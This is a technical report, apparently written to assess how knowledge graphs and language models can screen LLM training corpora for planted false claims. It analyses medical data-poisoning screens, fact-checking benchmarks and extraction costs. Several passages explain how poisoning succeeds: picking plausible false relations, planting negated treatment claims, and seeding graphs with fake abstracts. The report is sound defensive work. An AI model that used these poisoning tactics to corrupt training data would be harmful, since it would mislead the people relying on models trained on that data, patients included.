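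The table gives average results from Shiralkar and colleagues on eight constructed test sets and six sets based on crowdworker-judged facts about real people. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Constructed sets | Crowd-judged sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ciampaglia and colleagues' formula | 0.90 | 0.87 |
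| Knowledge Stream | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Single best path, weighted by relation | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| PredPath | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| TransE | 0.75 | 0.64 |

No method was clearly best overall in statistical tests, and AUROC does not measure precision at a realistic base rate. Syed and colleagues later compared COPAAL with three of these methods, and it came first on most sets, scoring 0.94 for birthplaces. It scored only 0.73 on a set called Property, whose name suggests that its false statements gave the wrong relation between two suitable entities. The other methods did even worse on that set. This is worrying for checks on planted text because the false posts about the Australian bushfires also gave the wrong relation between suitable entities.

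### Why a plausible statement may be false

Shami and colleagues describe graph-only methods as tests of coherence, meaning that they measure how well a statement fits the graph's patterns. A statement can fit those patterns and still be false. For example, Syed and colleagues point out that being born in a country strongly suggests that a person has its nationality but does not formally imply it. A child born in the United States to foreign diplomats does not automatically become a citizen, yet the path in the graph from the child to the country looks the same as it does for anyone else born there.

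Good guesses can score highly as well. Syed and colleagues report that COPAAL gives a weight of 0.63 to the path from a person to a parent's birthplace, and 0.60 to the path to a child's birthplace. Suppose that a composer's mother and daughter were both born in Vienna and the graph has no birthplace for the composer. COPAAL combines the weights as

1 − (1 − 0.63) × (1 − 0.60) = 0.85

so "born in Vienna" gets a high score wherever the composer was really born. An attacker who wanted to plant a false birthplace could simply pick the family's home town.

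Shi and Weninger ran a similar test. In one task, the false statements paired state capitals with random other states, as in "Springfield is the capital of Ohio". In a harder task, the false statements paired each state with another of its large cities, as in "Chicago is the capital of Illinois". The table shows the AUROC for both tasks. Katz is an older method that counts all the paths between two entities and weights longer ones less.

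| Method | Capital of a random other state | Large city in the right state |
|---|---|---|
| Ciampaglia and colleagues' formula | 0.978 | 0.706 |
| Katz | 0.976 | 0.370 |
| TransE | 0.775 | 0.655 |
| PredPath | 0.999 | 0.920 |

Katz scored 0.370, which is worse than guessing, so it tended to rank other big cities above the real capital. PredPath scored much better because it had learned what makes a city a capital. But it needed labelled examples of the relation to learn this, and state capitals have an unusually clear pattern in the graph. It is hard to think of a similar pattern for whether a drug causes a rare side effect.

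Conversely, a true statement about an obscure person or a new drug may score low because the graph has few links for that person or drug. Path scores and embeddings are therefore a poor basis for marking a statement as false. They are better suited to deciding which unknown statements to examine first, although an attacker's lies will be among the last examined if they are plausible.

### Language models that read the graph

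A language model can judge a claim directly from the triples around the claim's entities, without a fixed formula. The benchmark FactKG tests this with 108,000 English claims based on DBpedia facts. Some claims can be checked against a single triple, while others require several triples, a chain of links or an understanding of negation. Each claim is labeled either supported or refuted, in about equal numbers.

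Gautam and Pop (2024), in *FactGenius*, built one of the stronger systems for FactKG. It works in three steps:

1. Llama 3 receives the claim and a list of the relations that each entity has in the graph, and picks the relevant ones.
2. A program compares the chosen names with the real ones, which corrects small spelling differences and removes relations that Llama 3 made up.
3. RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on FactKG, reads the claim with the remaining triples and gives the verdict.

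In one example, the mass of the asteroid 1097 Vicia is 4.1 kg in the claim but 9.8 in the triple retrieved from the graph. The conflict is easy to see once the right triple has been retrieved.

Models that saw only the claim were right 61% to 68% of the time. Two earlier systems that used graph evidence, KG-GPT and GEAR, reached 72% and 77%. FactGenius reached 87% with a reduced graph that contained only the relations needed for FactKG, and 84% with all of DBpedia. Most of the gain depended on the trained model in the last step. When Llama 3 gave the verdict instead, with the same kind of evidence, accuracy was 68% overall and about 52% on negated claims, which is close to chance. Current models are much better at interpreting text than Llama 3 or RoBERTa and would very likely be more accurate.

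The harder problem is that the FactKG benchmark has no label for "unknown", so a system never has to report that the graph can't settle a claim, which would often be the right answer for web text. A developer who used such a system would have to add a third label and test it on claims that the graph doesn't cover. Otherwise the model may judge those claims by what it learned in training, which could include the planted falsehood.

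ClaimVer, which Dammu and colleagues published in 2024, is closer to the kind of tool required here. It highlights each claim in a text, compares it with a knowledge graph, and shows the relevant triples with a short explanation. It can also report that the graph has no evidence on a claim.

### Using text when the graph has no answer

One way to fill gaps in the graph is to add facts from text. ShallKnow, a system by Qudus and colleagues, collects Wikipedia articles about the entities in question, has a language model simplify them, and extracts triples with REBEL and ReLiK. If those tools find too little, the language model extracts triples as well. In samples checked by two experts, 86% of the new triples with existing relations and 89% of those with new relations were correct.

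On three test sets, the added triples raised COPAAL's AUROC from 0.53, 0.79 and 0.51 with Wikidata alone to 0.55, 0.90 and 0.75. Two of the starting scores are close to guessing, which shows how little path methods can do with a sparse graph. The additions mainly raised the scores of true statements and had less effect on false ones. Qudus and colleagues expected this, because people write down true statements far more often than false ones. Extra text may therefore help confirm many true statements without catching many more planted falsehoods. It also carries the risk that Yang and colleagues demonstrated with fake abstracts, since a false sentence in the added text becomes a false triple in the reference graph.

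The other way is to keep the graph as it is and search for passages that settle each unknown statement. In the FactCheck benchmark described earlier, web search helped more with made-up false facts than with real errors. It also made the four open models agree more often. They split evenly on 14% to 21% of FactBench facts without search and on 6% with it. Shami and colleagues caution that this may be partly because the models saw the same evidence. If a planted page is among the search results, all four models could make the same mistake.

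A check on training data should search a closed collection, such as reviewed medical articles or textbooks, rather than the open web. An open search on a topic with little coverage could return pages from the campaign that the check is meant to find. If the search finds nothing, the verdict should stay "unknown", because Adam and Kliegr's test showed that a model often fails to confirm true statements.

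### From statements to a verdict on the document

The simplest rule for a whole document is to flag it if the check contradicts any statement in it. This rule can find a single planted sentence on a long page, but the chance of wrongly flagging a sound document grows with the number of statements. Suppose a sound document has 20 true statements and the check wrongly contradicts each with a probability of 2%. If the errors are independent, the check would flag 33% of such documents (1 − 0.98^20).

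In general, the share of sound documents flagged is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, where f is the error rate per statement and n is the number of statements:

| Statements in the document | f = 2% | f = 0.5% | f = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 33% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 5% |

To keep false alarms to 1% of documents with 20 statements each, the check can wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 true statements. None of the systems described so far comes close to that error rate. The risk of a false alarm grows with the number of statements in a document, so a fixed rule would flag encyclopaedia articles far more often than forum posts.

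Requiring two contradictions would cut the false alarm rate for a page of 20 statements from 33% to 6%. But if one of the 20 statements is planted and the check has an 80% chance of catching it, requiring two contradictions would flag only 27% of such pages, compared with 86% when one is enough. Averaging, as in FAITH, has the same weakness. It makes more sense to keep flagging pages on one contradiction and be stricter about what counts as one, for instance by accepting only conflicts found by a tested rule and not counting low path scores.

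Errors in real documents are rarely independent. If the linker confuses Franz Liszt with his father Adam, every statement about Liszt's birth, teachers and works may conflict with the graph. When errors cluster, the check flags fewer sound documents than the formula predicts, but each one it flags has several contradictions. These documents look especially suspicious, and requiring two contradictions before flagging doesn't filter them out. The check can reduce the problem by counting all contradictions that depend on the same linked entity as one, and by rechecking the link before flagging the document.

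## Results from two medical fact-checking systems

Two systems carry out every step of checking medical text, from extracting claims to giving a verdict on a whole passage. Alber and colleagues built a screen to catch harmful statements from poisoned models like those they had trained. FAITH, by Zhou and colleagues, grades the factual quality of models' answers. Both use a version of GPT-4 to extract the claims. They treat facts missing from the graph differently, which explains many of their errors.

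### How the screen by Alber and colleagues works

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* gives the example "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke". This is true, since a hemorrhagic stroke is a bleed in the brain and aspirin makes bleeding worse. The screen handles it as follows:

1. Extract. GPT-4 turns the passage into triples. The prompt asks for a few confident triples instead of many doubtful ones, and tells the model to leave out vague terms such as "a medication".
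2. Embed. MedCPT, a small model trained on PubMed searches and the articles that users then clicked, turns each part of the triple into a list of 768 numbers. Terms with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Match. A program finds the concepts and relations in the graph with the closest numbers. This lets "lung cancer" match "lung carcinoma". The example becomes (aspirin, may treat, hemorrhagic stroke).
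4. Look up. The graph doesn't contain that triple, so the provisional verdict is "false".
5. Reverse if negated. A standard language-processing library, spaCy, finds the "not" in "does not treat", and the program changes the verdict to "true".
6. Judge the passage. One failed triple seems to be enough to flag the whole passage, judging by how the error rates change from triples to passages.

The team added the fifth step to fix a problem they found early in development. The embedding models tended to match negated relations to their positive counterparts, which dropped the "not".

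If the graph has an almost exact match for a name in the text, the program discards looser candidates before the lookup. Without this rule, the program could confuse similar names, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes, and accept a false claim about type 1 because it finds a matching fact about type 2.

The reference graph was a cut-down version of BIOS with 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triples. The team removed the synonyms and used MedCPT to match different names for the same concept.

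Steps 4 and 5 together create a weakness. The screen uses a closed-world reading, which treats anything missing from the graph as false, so if the graph lacks a treatment that works, the screen will accept a claim that the treatment doesn't work. This attack is realistic. When the team had GPT-3.5 write fake medical articles, the neurosurgery prompt included a suggestion to claim that a procedure is not effective for its usual purpose.

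### The false-positive rate behind the headline score

On whole passages, the screen had a precision of 0.803, a recall of 0.919, an F1 score of 0.857 and an accuracy of 0.781. (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the precision as 81.3%, but that would make the F1 score 0.863 rather than 0.857.) The supplement doesn't list a false-positive rate, but one can calculate it from the precision, recall and accuracy.

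Let h be the share of test passages that were harmful. The screen caught 0.919h and missed 0.081h. At a precision of 0.803, the harmless passages it flagged amount to 0.919h × 0.197 / 0.803, or 0.225h. All the errors together are 0.306h, and an accuracy of 0.781 means that they make up 0.219 of the passages. So h is about 0.715. For every 1,000 passages, that gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
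|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 657 | 58 | 715 |
| Harmless | 161 | 124 | 285 |

The screen therefore flagged about 56% of the harmless passages. Its precision still looks good because about 71% of the passages were harmful, so most flags would have been right even if the screen had flagged passages at random. A program that flagged every passage would have a precision of 0.715 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of about 0.83. The screen's F1 score was only about 0.02 higher, though its lead in accuracy was larger, at 78% against 71%.

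The same calculation works for single triples, where precision was 0.797, recall 0.813 and accuracy 0.724. These figures imply that about 70% of the triples were harmful and that the screen flagged about 48% of the harmless ones. Recall and the false-positive rate are both higher for passages than for triples, as expected if one failed triple is enough to flag a passage. But if each harmless passage had contained two triples with independent errors, the screen would have flagged 73% of them (1 − 0.52²). It flagged 56%, which suggests that many passages yielded only one triple, or that the errors clustered.

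The lookup itself made few errors in a simulation with 100,000 triples, which the team either took straight from the graph or made false by shuffling their parts. Precision was 1.000 and recall 0.988. In that test, the graph contained every true statement by design, and all the names already matched the graph's wording. The errors on real passages must therefore come mostly from extraction, from matching free wording to the graph, and from gaps in the graph, but the results don't show how much each contributes.

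A version with manual extraction had an F1 score of 0.865 on passages, a much better result than its closeness to 0.857 suggests. Its precision of 0.809, recall of 0.930 and accuracy of 0.855 imply that only half of its test passages were harmful, so flagging everything would have scored just 0.67. These figures also imply a false-positive rate of 22%. Better extraction can't be credited with the whole improvement, because the test passages were evidently different and may have been easier.

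### Changing the graph, the embeddings and the rules

Alber and colleagues also replaced parts of the screen one at a time. BioClinicalBERT is an embedding model trained on hospital notes, and BERT-base is a general-purpose one. The table's last column and last row are calculated from the published figures.

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS with MedCPT | 0.803 | 0.919 | 0.857 | 56% |
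| BIOS with BioClinicalBERT | 0.743 | 0.928 | 0.825 | 80% |
| BIOS with BERT-base | 0.736 | 0.928 | 0.821 | 83% |
| UMLS with MedCPT | 0.721 | 0.945 | 0.818 | 92% |
| Flag every passage | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 100% |

All of the alternatives had a slightly lower F1 score than a program that flags everything. They had higher recall than the main version, but only because they flagged more claims, both true and false. Under a closed-world reading, which treats any claim missing from the graph as false, an empty graph would have perfect recall. Recall is therefore almost useless for judging this kind of screen unless the false-positive rate is reported with it.

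F1 scores show little of the difference between the graphs. Replacing BIOS with UMLS lowers F1 by only 0.039 but raises the share of harmless passages flagged from 56% to 92%.

The next table shows the effect of adding the rules in turn, measured on single triples. Again, the last column is a calculation.

| Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless triples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching only | 0.797 | 0.746 | 0.771 | 44% |
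| Negation added | 0.824 | 0.740 | 0.779 | 37% |
| Preference for exact matches added | 0.796 | 0.812 | 0.804 | 48% |
| Incompatible relations added | 0.797 | 0.813 | 0.805 | 48% |

Handling negation was the only change that clearly reduced false alarms, and it lowered recall very little. Preferring exact matches raised F1 the most, but it did so by making the screen stricter on true and false statements alike. True statements that would have passed on a loose match were now flagged, so false alarms rose from 37% to 48%. This still raises F1 in a test set where 70% of the triples are harmful. On mostly true text, the added false alarms would outweigh the gain in detection, so a developer should probably leave the rule out or loosen it.

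The last rule deals with relations that exclude each other. If the text says that a drug is contraindicated in a disease, the candidate relations may include "may treat" as well as the closest match, "contraindicated in". The rule removes "may treat" so that a fact about treatment can't count as support for a claim of contraindication. It added only 0.001 to the score, and the team left it out of the main configuration because someone has to write the list of conflicts by hand. A closed-world check has little need for such rules because it already rejects any claim whose triple is missing, but they could be more useful in an open-world check, which can reject a claim only by finding a contradiction.

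### BIOS and UMLS as reference graphs

UMLS is hard to tamper with, but that helps little if it lacks the facts to be checked. In tests by Alber and colleagues, UMLS captured about 11% of true relationships. For example, they report that no route through UMLS connects appendicitis and appendectomy, the operation to remove the appendix.

UMLS is large, with counts ranging from the 23 million relationships that Zhou and colleagues used to the 78 million in *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), presumably because releases and counting rules differ. But many of the relationships are of little use for checking advice. In the extract used for *Diversifying Knowledge Enhancement of Biomedical Language Models using Adapter Modules* (2023), the most common relations were "has finding site", with 367,237 triples, "has method" and "has associated morphology". The first links a disease to the part of the body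 where it occurs. None of the six most common relations was about treatment.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) built BIOS very differently, by running trained models over PubMed abstracts and papers to find medical terms, group synonyms and extract relations. The first release had 4.1 million concepts and 7.3 million triples. About 5.7 million of those triples only put a concept in a category, such as (tumor cell, is a, cell), or give the same link in reverse. The models extracted about 1.1 million relations from sentences, and another 877,000 came directly from Wikidata.

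The paper reports an average precision of 97% for the relation extractor, but precision was lower for the relations that matter most here, at 90.6% for "may treat" and 78.6% for "may cause". Both of these figures come from few examples, probably 29 right out of 32 and 11 out of 14, judging by the size of the test set. The extractor's answers were scored against Wikidata, not by doctors. Alber and colleagues must have used a later release, since their graph had relations such as "contraindicated in" that the first release lacked. The 90.6% figure therefore can't be taken as the accuracy of the treatment triples in their graph, but it is a reason to check a sample of those triples before trusting them.

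BIOS also has weaknesses that UMLS avoids. Its extractor scores each sentence separately and accepts a relation if the probability is above 0.5, so one false sentence in one paper could add a triple. Yang and colleagues used fake abstracts to exploit this kind of graph. BIOS also includes triples from Wikidata, which anyone can edit. However, Yu and colleagues record the sentences and documents each extracted triple came from. A developer could use this record to drop every treatment supported by only one paper, though this would lower coverage further.

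The choice is between a graph that is hard to tamper with and one that contains more of the relevant facts. BIOS clearly gave better results for a check that looks up exact triples. FAITH got useful results from UMLS because it doesn't need the graph to contain the exact triple.

### How FAITH scores an answer

FAITH starts by having GPT-4o list the medical entities in an answer and then the relations between them. The prompt includes five examples written by clinicians. It asks for claims over several rounds, then tells the model to check its list for errors. In tests on two sets of biomedical text, the extra rounds mainly raised recall, and the check mainly preserved precision. Cheaper open models did slightly worse, and GPT-4o was barely better than GPT-4o mini.

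The next step links the entities to UMLS codes and sets aside, as "unverifiable", any claim with an unmatched entity. For the rest, FAITH finds the shortest path in the graph between the two entities and gives the claim this score:

```
W = S / ( sum over v of [ e^(100 × PR(v)) / u(v) ]  +  1 / u(last) )
```

- S is the average similarity between the relations on the path and the claimed relation. It comes from embeddings, so "treats" and "may treat" should have a similarity close to 1.
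- v stands for each entity between the two ends of the path.
- PR(v) is the PageRank of that entity, a measure of how central it is in the graph. Search engines used the same measure to rank web pages.
- u(v) measures how closely the relation leading to v is associated with the claimed relation in the graph, and u(last) does the same for the final relation on the path. Higher values mean a closer association.

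The following examples use invented numbers. If a direct link joins the two entities, there is nothing to sum, so with S = 0.9 and u(last) = 0.8, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the path goes through one fairly obscure entity with a PageRank of 0.0001, and S = 0.6, u(v) = 0.8 and u(last) = 0.5, the denominator is 1.01/0.8 + 1/0.5 = 3.26 and the score is 0.18. If that entity is instead extremely central, with a PageRank of 0.01, the score falls to 0.11.

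For nearly all paths, the score depends on the length and the relations, and the discount for central entities has little effect. PageRank values normally add up to 1 across a graph, so the average in a graph with 3.4 million concepts is about 0.0000003. Even an entity with a PageRank of 0.001 raises its term by only about 10%, and at most a thousand entities could be that central.

Scores run from −1 to 1, and Zhou and colleagues interpret a negative score as a contradiction. Only S can make a score negative, which requires the embeddings to give opposite relations a negative similarity. They may not always do so. Alber and colleagues had to add their negation rule because embedding models matched "does not treat" to "may treat". If "indication" and "contraindication" also get similar numbers, FAITH could give a good score to a claim that recommends a drug for a disease in which it is dangerous.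 This deserves a direct test, since Zhou and colleagues used the same pair of relations to explain why path length alone isn't enough.

Finally, FAITH averages the scores of all the claims that it could link.

### FAITH's results

To compare FAITH with expert judgement, Zhou and colleagues recruited 20 clinicians in the UK, each with at least five years of practice. The clinicians rated responses to 16 questions from a medical exam set. Each response was either the official answer or one written by GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. At least two clinicians rated each response, and their agreement was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

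FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.696 with the ratings, the highest of any method tested. The other methods included Ciampaglia and colleagues' formula, TransE and a method that uses a language model as the judge. BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with a reference answer, had a correlation of only 0.081.

A correlation of 0.696 means that FAITH's scores account for roughly half of the variation in the clinicians' ratings (0.696² = 0.48). The sample was small, with at most 48 responses (16 questions and three possible sources), which would put the 95% confidence interval for the correlation at about 0.51 to 0.82. Some of the correlation may come from differences between the three sources, since the clinicians rated the official answers highest and Llama 3.1 lowest. Telling good sources from poor ones is useful for comparing models, but less relevant to finding one bad page on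 an otherwise respectable site.

In a further test, closer to what a corpus check needs, clinicians picked out the most incorrect claim in each response they had given less than full marks for factuality. FAITH's lowest-scoring claims matched their choices with a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.59, for an F1 score of 0.62. In 83.6% of the responses, the clinicians' choice was among the five claims with the lowest scores. The strength of this last result depends on the number of claims per response, because five claims picked at random would include the right one half the time if there were ten claims and a quarter of the time if there were twenty.

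When GPT-4o reworded the answers without changing the medical terms or the relations between them, FAITH's scores varied by about 1.4% of their average, while BLEU-4 scores varied by about 91%. FAITH's scores had a correlation of 0.61 with expert judgements of 345 clinical trial summaries. They were also higher for true claims than for false ones on two sets of medical claims, with 750 and 300 items.

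Zhou and colleagues then damaged the graph in three ways. They deleted 20% of the links at random, deleted 20% of the entities along with their links, or added 20% more links, all false. Deleting entities and adding false links each made the results worse. Deleting only links evidently mattered less, probably because a dense graph usually has another short path between the same two entities.

That robustness has a drawback. If FAITH's score hardly changes when a fifth of the facts are missing, much of the score must come from the neighbourhood of the two entities and not from the fact itself. Plausible falsehoods link entities in the same kind of neighbourhood, so they could score well too. The false links in this test were also random, whereas an attacker would choose links that help a particular claim, so we can infer little from a random 20% about the effect of a few chosen links.

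In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o withhold the answers with the lowest FAITH scores, varying the share withheld from 5% to half. This raised the accuracy of the remaining answers more than withholding answers based on the model's own uncertainty did. FAITH may therefore be better for ranking text for closer inspection than for making final judgments about it.

### Absent facts in the two systems

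The screen by Alber and colleagues counts a fact as false if it is absent from the knowledge graph. FAITH sets a claim aside only if the graph lacks one of the claim's entities. If the graph has both entities but no direct link between them, FAITH scores the claim by the shortest path it can find.

*TripleCheck* (González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek, 2025), a third medical system, separates the cases more clearly. It checks answers from systems that retrieve documents by comparing each claim with both the retrieved documents and a large graph built at the drug company Novo Nordisk from research papers, patents and clinical trials.

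| Situation | Alber and colleagues | FAITH | TripleCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entity in the claim is not in the graph | The nearest concept stands in for it, and the verdict is usually "false" | "Unverifiable", and left out of the average | Checked against text only |
| Both entities are there, but no link | "False" | A score from the shortest path, often low | "Unsupported", unless documents that mention both entities settle it |
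| The graph holds the opposite claim | "False", because the claimed triple is missing | Depends on how similar the two relations' embeddings are | "Contradicted" |

The screen raises a false alarm whenever a true triple is missing from the graph. It flagged about 90% of the harmless triples with UMLS and about 48% with BIOS, so even with BIOS, the graph, extraction and matching together confirmed only about half of what was true. Removing these false alarms requires a fuller graph or a different interpretation of missing triples, rather than better matching rules.

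FAITH mostly errs in the other direction, by missing falsehoods. An invented drug has no UMLS code, so the central claim of a page about it would get no score, and the page's average would come from the true statements around that claim. A false claim can also score well if it links two closely connected entities. In a graph that recorded where in the body diseases and operations occur, appendicitis and appendectomy would be two steps apart, with the appendix in between. Appendicitis would be equally close to any other operation on the appendix, whether or not that operation treats it.

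When TripleCheck labels a claim "unsupported", a person still has to work out why. González and colleagues note that such a claim may be new science or a baseless assertion, or may reflect a gap in the graph. On SciFact, a benchmark of scientific claims, TripleCheck reached an F1 score of 0.70. About 10% of the claims that SciFact labels as unsupported or contradicted had support in the graph, including the well-established fact that a lack of vitamin B12 raises levels of homocysteine in the blood. SciFact's label for that claim was based only on the paper supplied with it, rather than on wider medical knowledge.

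A corpus check could combine parts of both systems by using BIOS for treatments, UMLS codes for names, and separate labels for "contradicted" and "unsupported" claims. No one has measured how well this combination works.

### From model answers to training text

The texts in these tests were easier to check than training text. To judge how often the poisoned models produced harmful text, Alber and colleagues gave them prompts such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks". Responses to such prompts are short and stay on one medical topic. FAITH's main tests used answers to medical questions. In both cases the text is a model's own answer, so it normally presents its claims as true.

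Text length affects the results most. The screen wrongly failed about 48% of harmless triples. If these errors were independent, it would flag more than 99% of web pages containing ten true medical claims (1 − 0.52^10). Clustered errors would lower this rate, but it would still be far above the 56% for short passages. FAITH, by contrast, could miss a false claim on a long page, because one claim hardly changes the page's average score. Using the lowest score instead would help, but long pages would then score lower than short ones simply because they contain more claims.

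Names are another difficulty. A model asked about a drug tends to write its standard name, but a forum post may contain a brand name, a nickname or a misspelling, and the sentence with the claim may only say "it". The screen would match some of these to the wrong concept and mark the claim as false. FAITH would mark more claims as unverifiable, so a badly spelled page could be scored on only two or three of its claims. BIOS has an advantage here because it was built from terms as people write them and kept many of their misspellings. For example, many of its 60 English names for lupus are misspelled. Alber and colleagues removed such variants from their version, but a developer checking web text might want to restore them.

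Web pages also contain more claims that their authors reject than model answers do, and neither system stores who makes a claim. Health websites often mention debunked cures, for example, but a model rarely does when answering a medical question. Research papers pose a milder version of this problem because they often state a hypothesis that their results don't support.

Exam questions mostly cover settled medicine, which the graphs represent better than new findings. A training corpus also contains recent trials, rare diseases and drugs with only a handful of papers. The screen would reject many claims about these because the graphs don't contain them, and a developer who deleted the flagged pages would disproportionately remove the newest medical knowledge.

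The graph may have been built from some of the same text it is used to check, and the check would then miss any falsehood that appears in both. BIOS was built from PubMed, and PubMed papers and abstracts contain most of the medical concepts in the Pile, the corpus that Alber and colleagues poisoned. The graph is more independent of web pages and forum posts, but it probably covers them less well.

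Alber and colleagues could test the screen much more directly by running it on their full-length fake articles and on genuine documents from the Pile about the same medical concepts. This would show how many of the planted articles it catches and how many genuine documents it flags.

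## The cost of checking a whole training corpus

Having a language model read a corpus of 10 trillion tokens costs $1 million at $0.10 per million tokens, which Libnanews' *Costs of AI* (2026) lists as the November 2026 rate for GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. The developer also pays for the triples the model writes, any second pass to verify them, and linking and lookup.

### One pass over every document

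GPT-6 Luna's output costs $0.50 per million tokens, five times as much as its input, so the bill depends heavily on how much the model writes. Bai, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoSchemaKG*, extracted about 12 triples joining two entities from each chunk of web text, with up to 1,024 tokens in a chunk. If a triple takes about 20 tokens to write, the output is a little over a fifth of the input. Rounding that to a fifth gives:

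- Reading: 10 trillion tokens at $0.10 per million, or $1 million.
- Writing the triples: 2 trillion tokens at $0.50 per million, or another $1 million.
- Verifying: the model rereads each document together with its triples (12 trillion tokens, $1.2 million) and writes a very short verdict (0.2 trillion tokens, $0.1 million).

The total is $3.3 million, not counting instructions. A 500-token prompt before every 1,000-token document would add $0.5 million per pass. Discounts could reduce the total. Google halves its prices for batch jobs, which don't need an immediate answer, and Google Cloud charges a tenth of the usual rate for repeated input on Gemini 3.7 Flash. A fuller record that keeps conditions, attribution and hedges, at about 100 tokens per claim, would raise the cost of writing from $1 million to $6 million.

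Stronger models cost far more. The table leaves out the cost of verification. The price for Gemini 4 Argon comes from Google Cloud, which doubled it on 1 December 2026 when a promotion ended.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | Reading and extraction, 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $2 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | $40 million |
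| Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon | $4 / $20 | $80 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $160 million |

These figures will soon be out of date. The Indian Express's *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model from $1 to $0.20 for input and from $6 to $1.20 for output. With that model, the $2 million pass would have cost $22 million before the cut and $4.4 million after it.

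A developer that runs its own models can compare the computation needed for checking with the computation needed for training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard approximation in which training takes 6 × P × D operations, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Reading takes 2 × P × D. A checker with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 8 / (3 × 100), or about 3%, of the computation for training a 100-billion-parameter model on the same text. The same checker needs 89% of the training computation for a model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, like the one in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*. That model's developers calculated that running an 8-billion-parameter classifier over their whole corpus would take more than 200,000 GPU-hours, so they looked for a method that needed less computation.

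### Large runs so far

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) linked entities in five training corpora, including the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, to index the documents that mention each entity. It used DBpedia Spotlight, an older linking tool that runs on ordinary processors. One machine with 128 cores took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes, or roughly 500 billion tokens at four bytes each.

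To count the documents relevant to a question, such as where Dante was born, the team looked for documents that mention both Dante and Florence. In a sample of 300 of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. An index like this can narrow down where to look for a claim, but documents often mention two names without connecting them.

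Bai and colleagues went further and extracted a graph. They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all of English Wikipedia, on abstracts of research papers, and on 3% of the Common Crawl text in an open corpus called Dolma:

| Source | Text chunks | GPU-hours | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.6 million | 14,300 | 450 million |
| Paper abstracts | 7.9 million | 11,800 | 328 million |
| Common Crawl | 35.0 million | 52,300 | 1.77 billion |

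The graphs also contain about 6 billion links that sort these items into general concepts. The GPU-hours come to almost exactly 1.5 per thousand chunks for all three sources, so they may have been estimated from a single measured rate.

Most of the triples would be useless for a lookup because they involve events, which the system writes as whole phrases. Only 414 million of the Common Crawl triples join two entities. A check could skip the event prompts and the sorting into concepts, so it would take much less time than Bai and colleagues needed.

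*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) shows how much faster labelling is. A 0.5-billion-parameter model labelled 23.6 billion web documents (24 trillion tokens) by subject, page type, quality and other features in about 90,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 512 GPUs. Replacing the original 32-billion-parameter model with this one made labelling only 3.6 times faster, because the smaller model still wrote 791 tokens per document. Cutting the output to 51 tokens made it another ten times faster. An extractor should therefore write nothing for a page with no checkable claim.

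The next table scales each run to 10 trillion tokens. The hardware differs, so only the large gaps mean much.

| Run | Task | Tokens processed | Time for 10 trillion tokens at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Entity linking | About 0.5 trillion | Just over a year on one 128-core machine |
| *Essential-Web v1.0* | Labelling | 24 trillion | 37,500 GPU-hours |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Term list, then a classifier | About 0.5 trillion | Roughly 55,000 GPU-hours |
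| Bai and colleagues | Triple extraction | At most 0.054 trillion | 14.6 million GPU-hours |

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, labelling would cost $75,000 and extraction would cost $29 million. The extraction cost is far higher than the $2 million for GPT-6 Luna, probably because Bai and colleagues used an older model and prompted it several times for each chunk. Either estimate is a reason to avoid running extraction on most of the corpus.

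### Screening in stages

O'Brien and colleagues built a screen of this kind to keep dangerous biology out of a training corpus. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 research papers, and the team kept 6,178 of the terms. A program then searched every document for them. Documents with fewer than two terms went straight into the corpus, and a small classifier checked the rest, 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents. On test documents, the term list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%.

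The whole process used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About two thirds of that went on preparing examples for the classifier, which needn't take more computation for a larger corpus. However, O'Brien and colleagues were looking for a topic, which has its own vocabulary. A false statement about aspirin uses the same words as a true one, so for fact-checking, a term list can only pick out the pages that need a closer look.

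The Yandex team behind the AliceAI model also filtered in stages, to select factual web pages. The filters kept about 95% of the relevant documents and passed only about 5% of the corpus to an 8-billion-parameter classifier, using less than a tenth of the compute needed to run that classifier on the whole corpus. A classifier with 0.5 billion parameters scored about as well as the large one overall, but it rejected many documents that turned out to be valuable for training, so using a small model in an early stage risks losing useful data.

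To work through an example for medical claims, suppose a crawl has 40 billion documents, and deduplication leaves 10 billion of about 1,000 tokens each, a reduction similar to the one in *Olmo 3*. These 10 billion include 1,000 different planted documents. The recall for names comes from O'Brien and colleagues, and I use the Yandex figure as a guide for the classifier.

 The other rates are assumptions.

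| Stage | Documents in | Documents passed on | Recall of the stage | Planted documents left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for names of drugs and diseases | 10 billion | 800 million | 98% | 980 | $10,000 |
| Small classifier for checkable claims | 800 million | 160 million | 95% | 931 | $6,000 |
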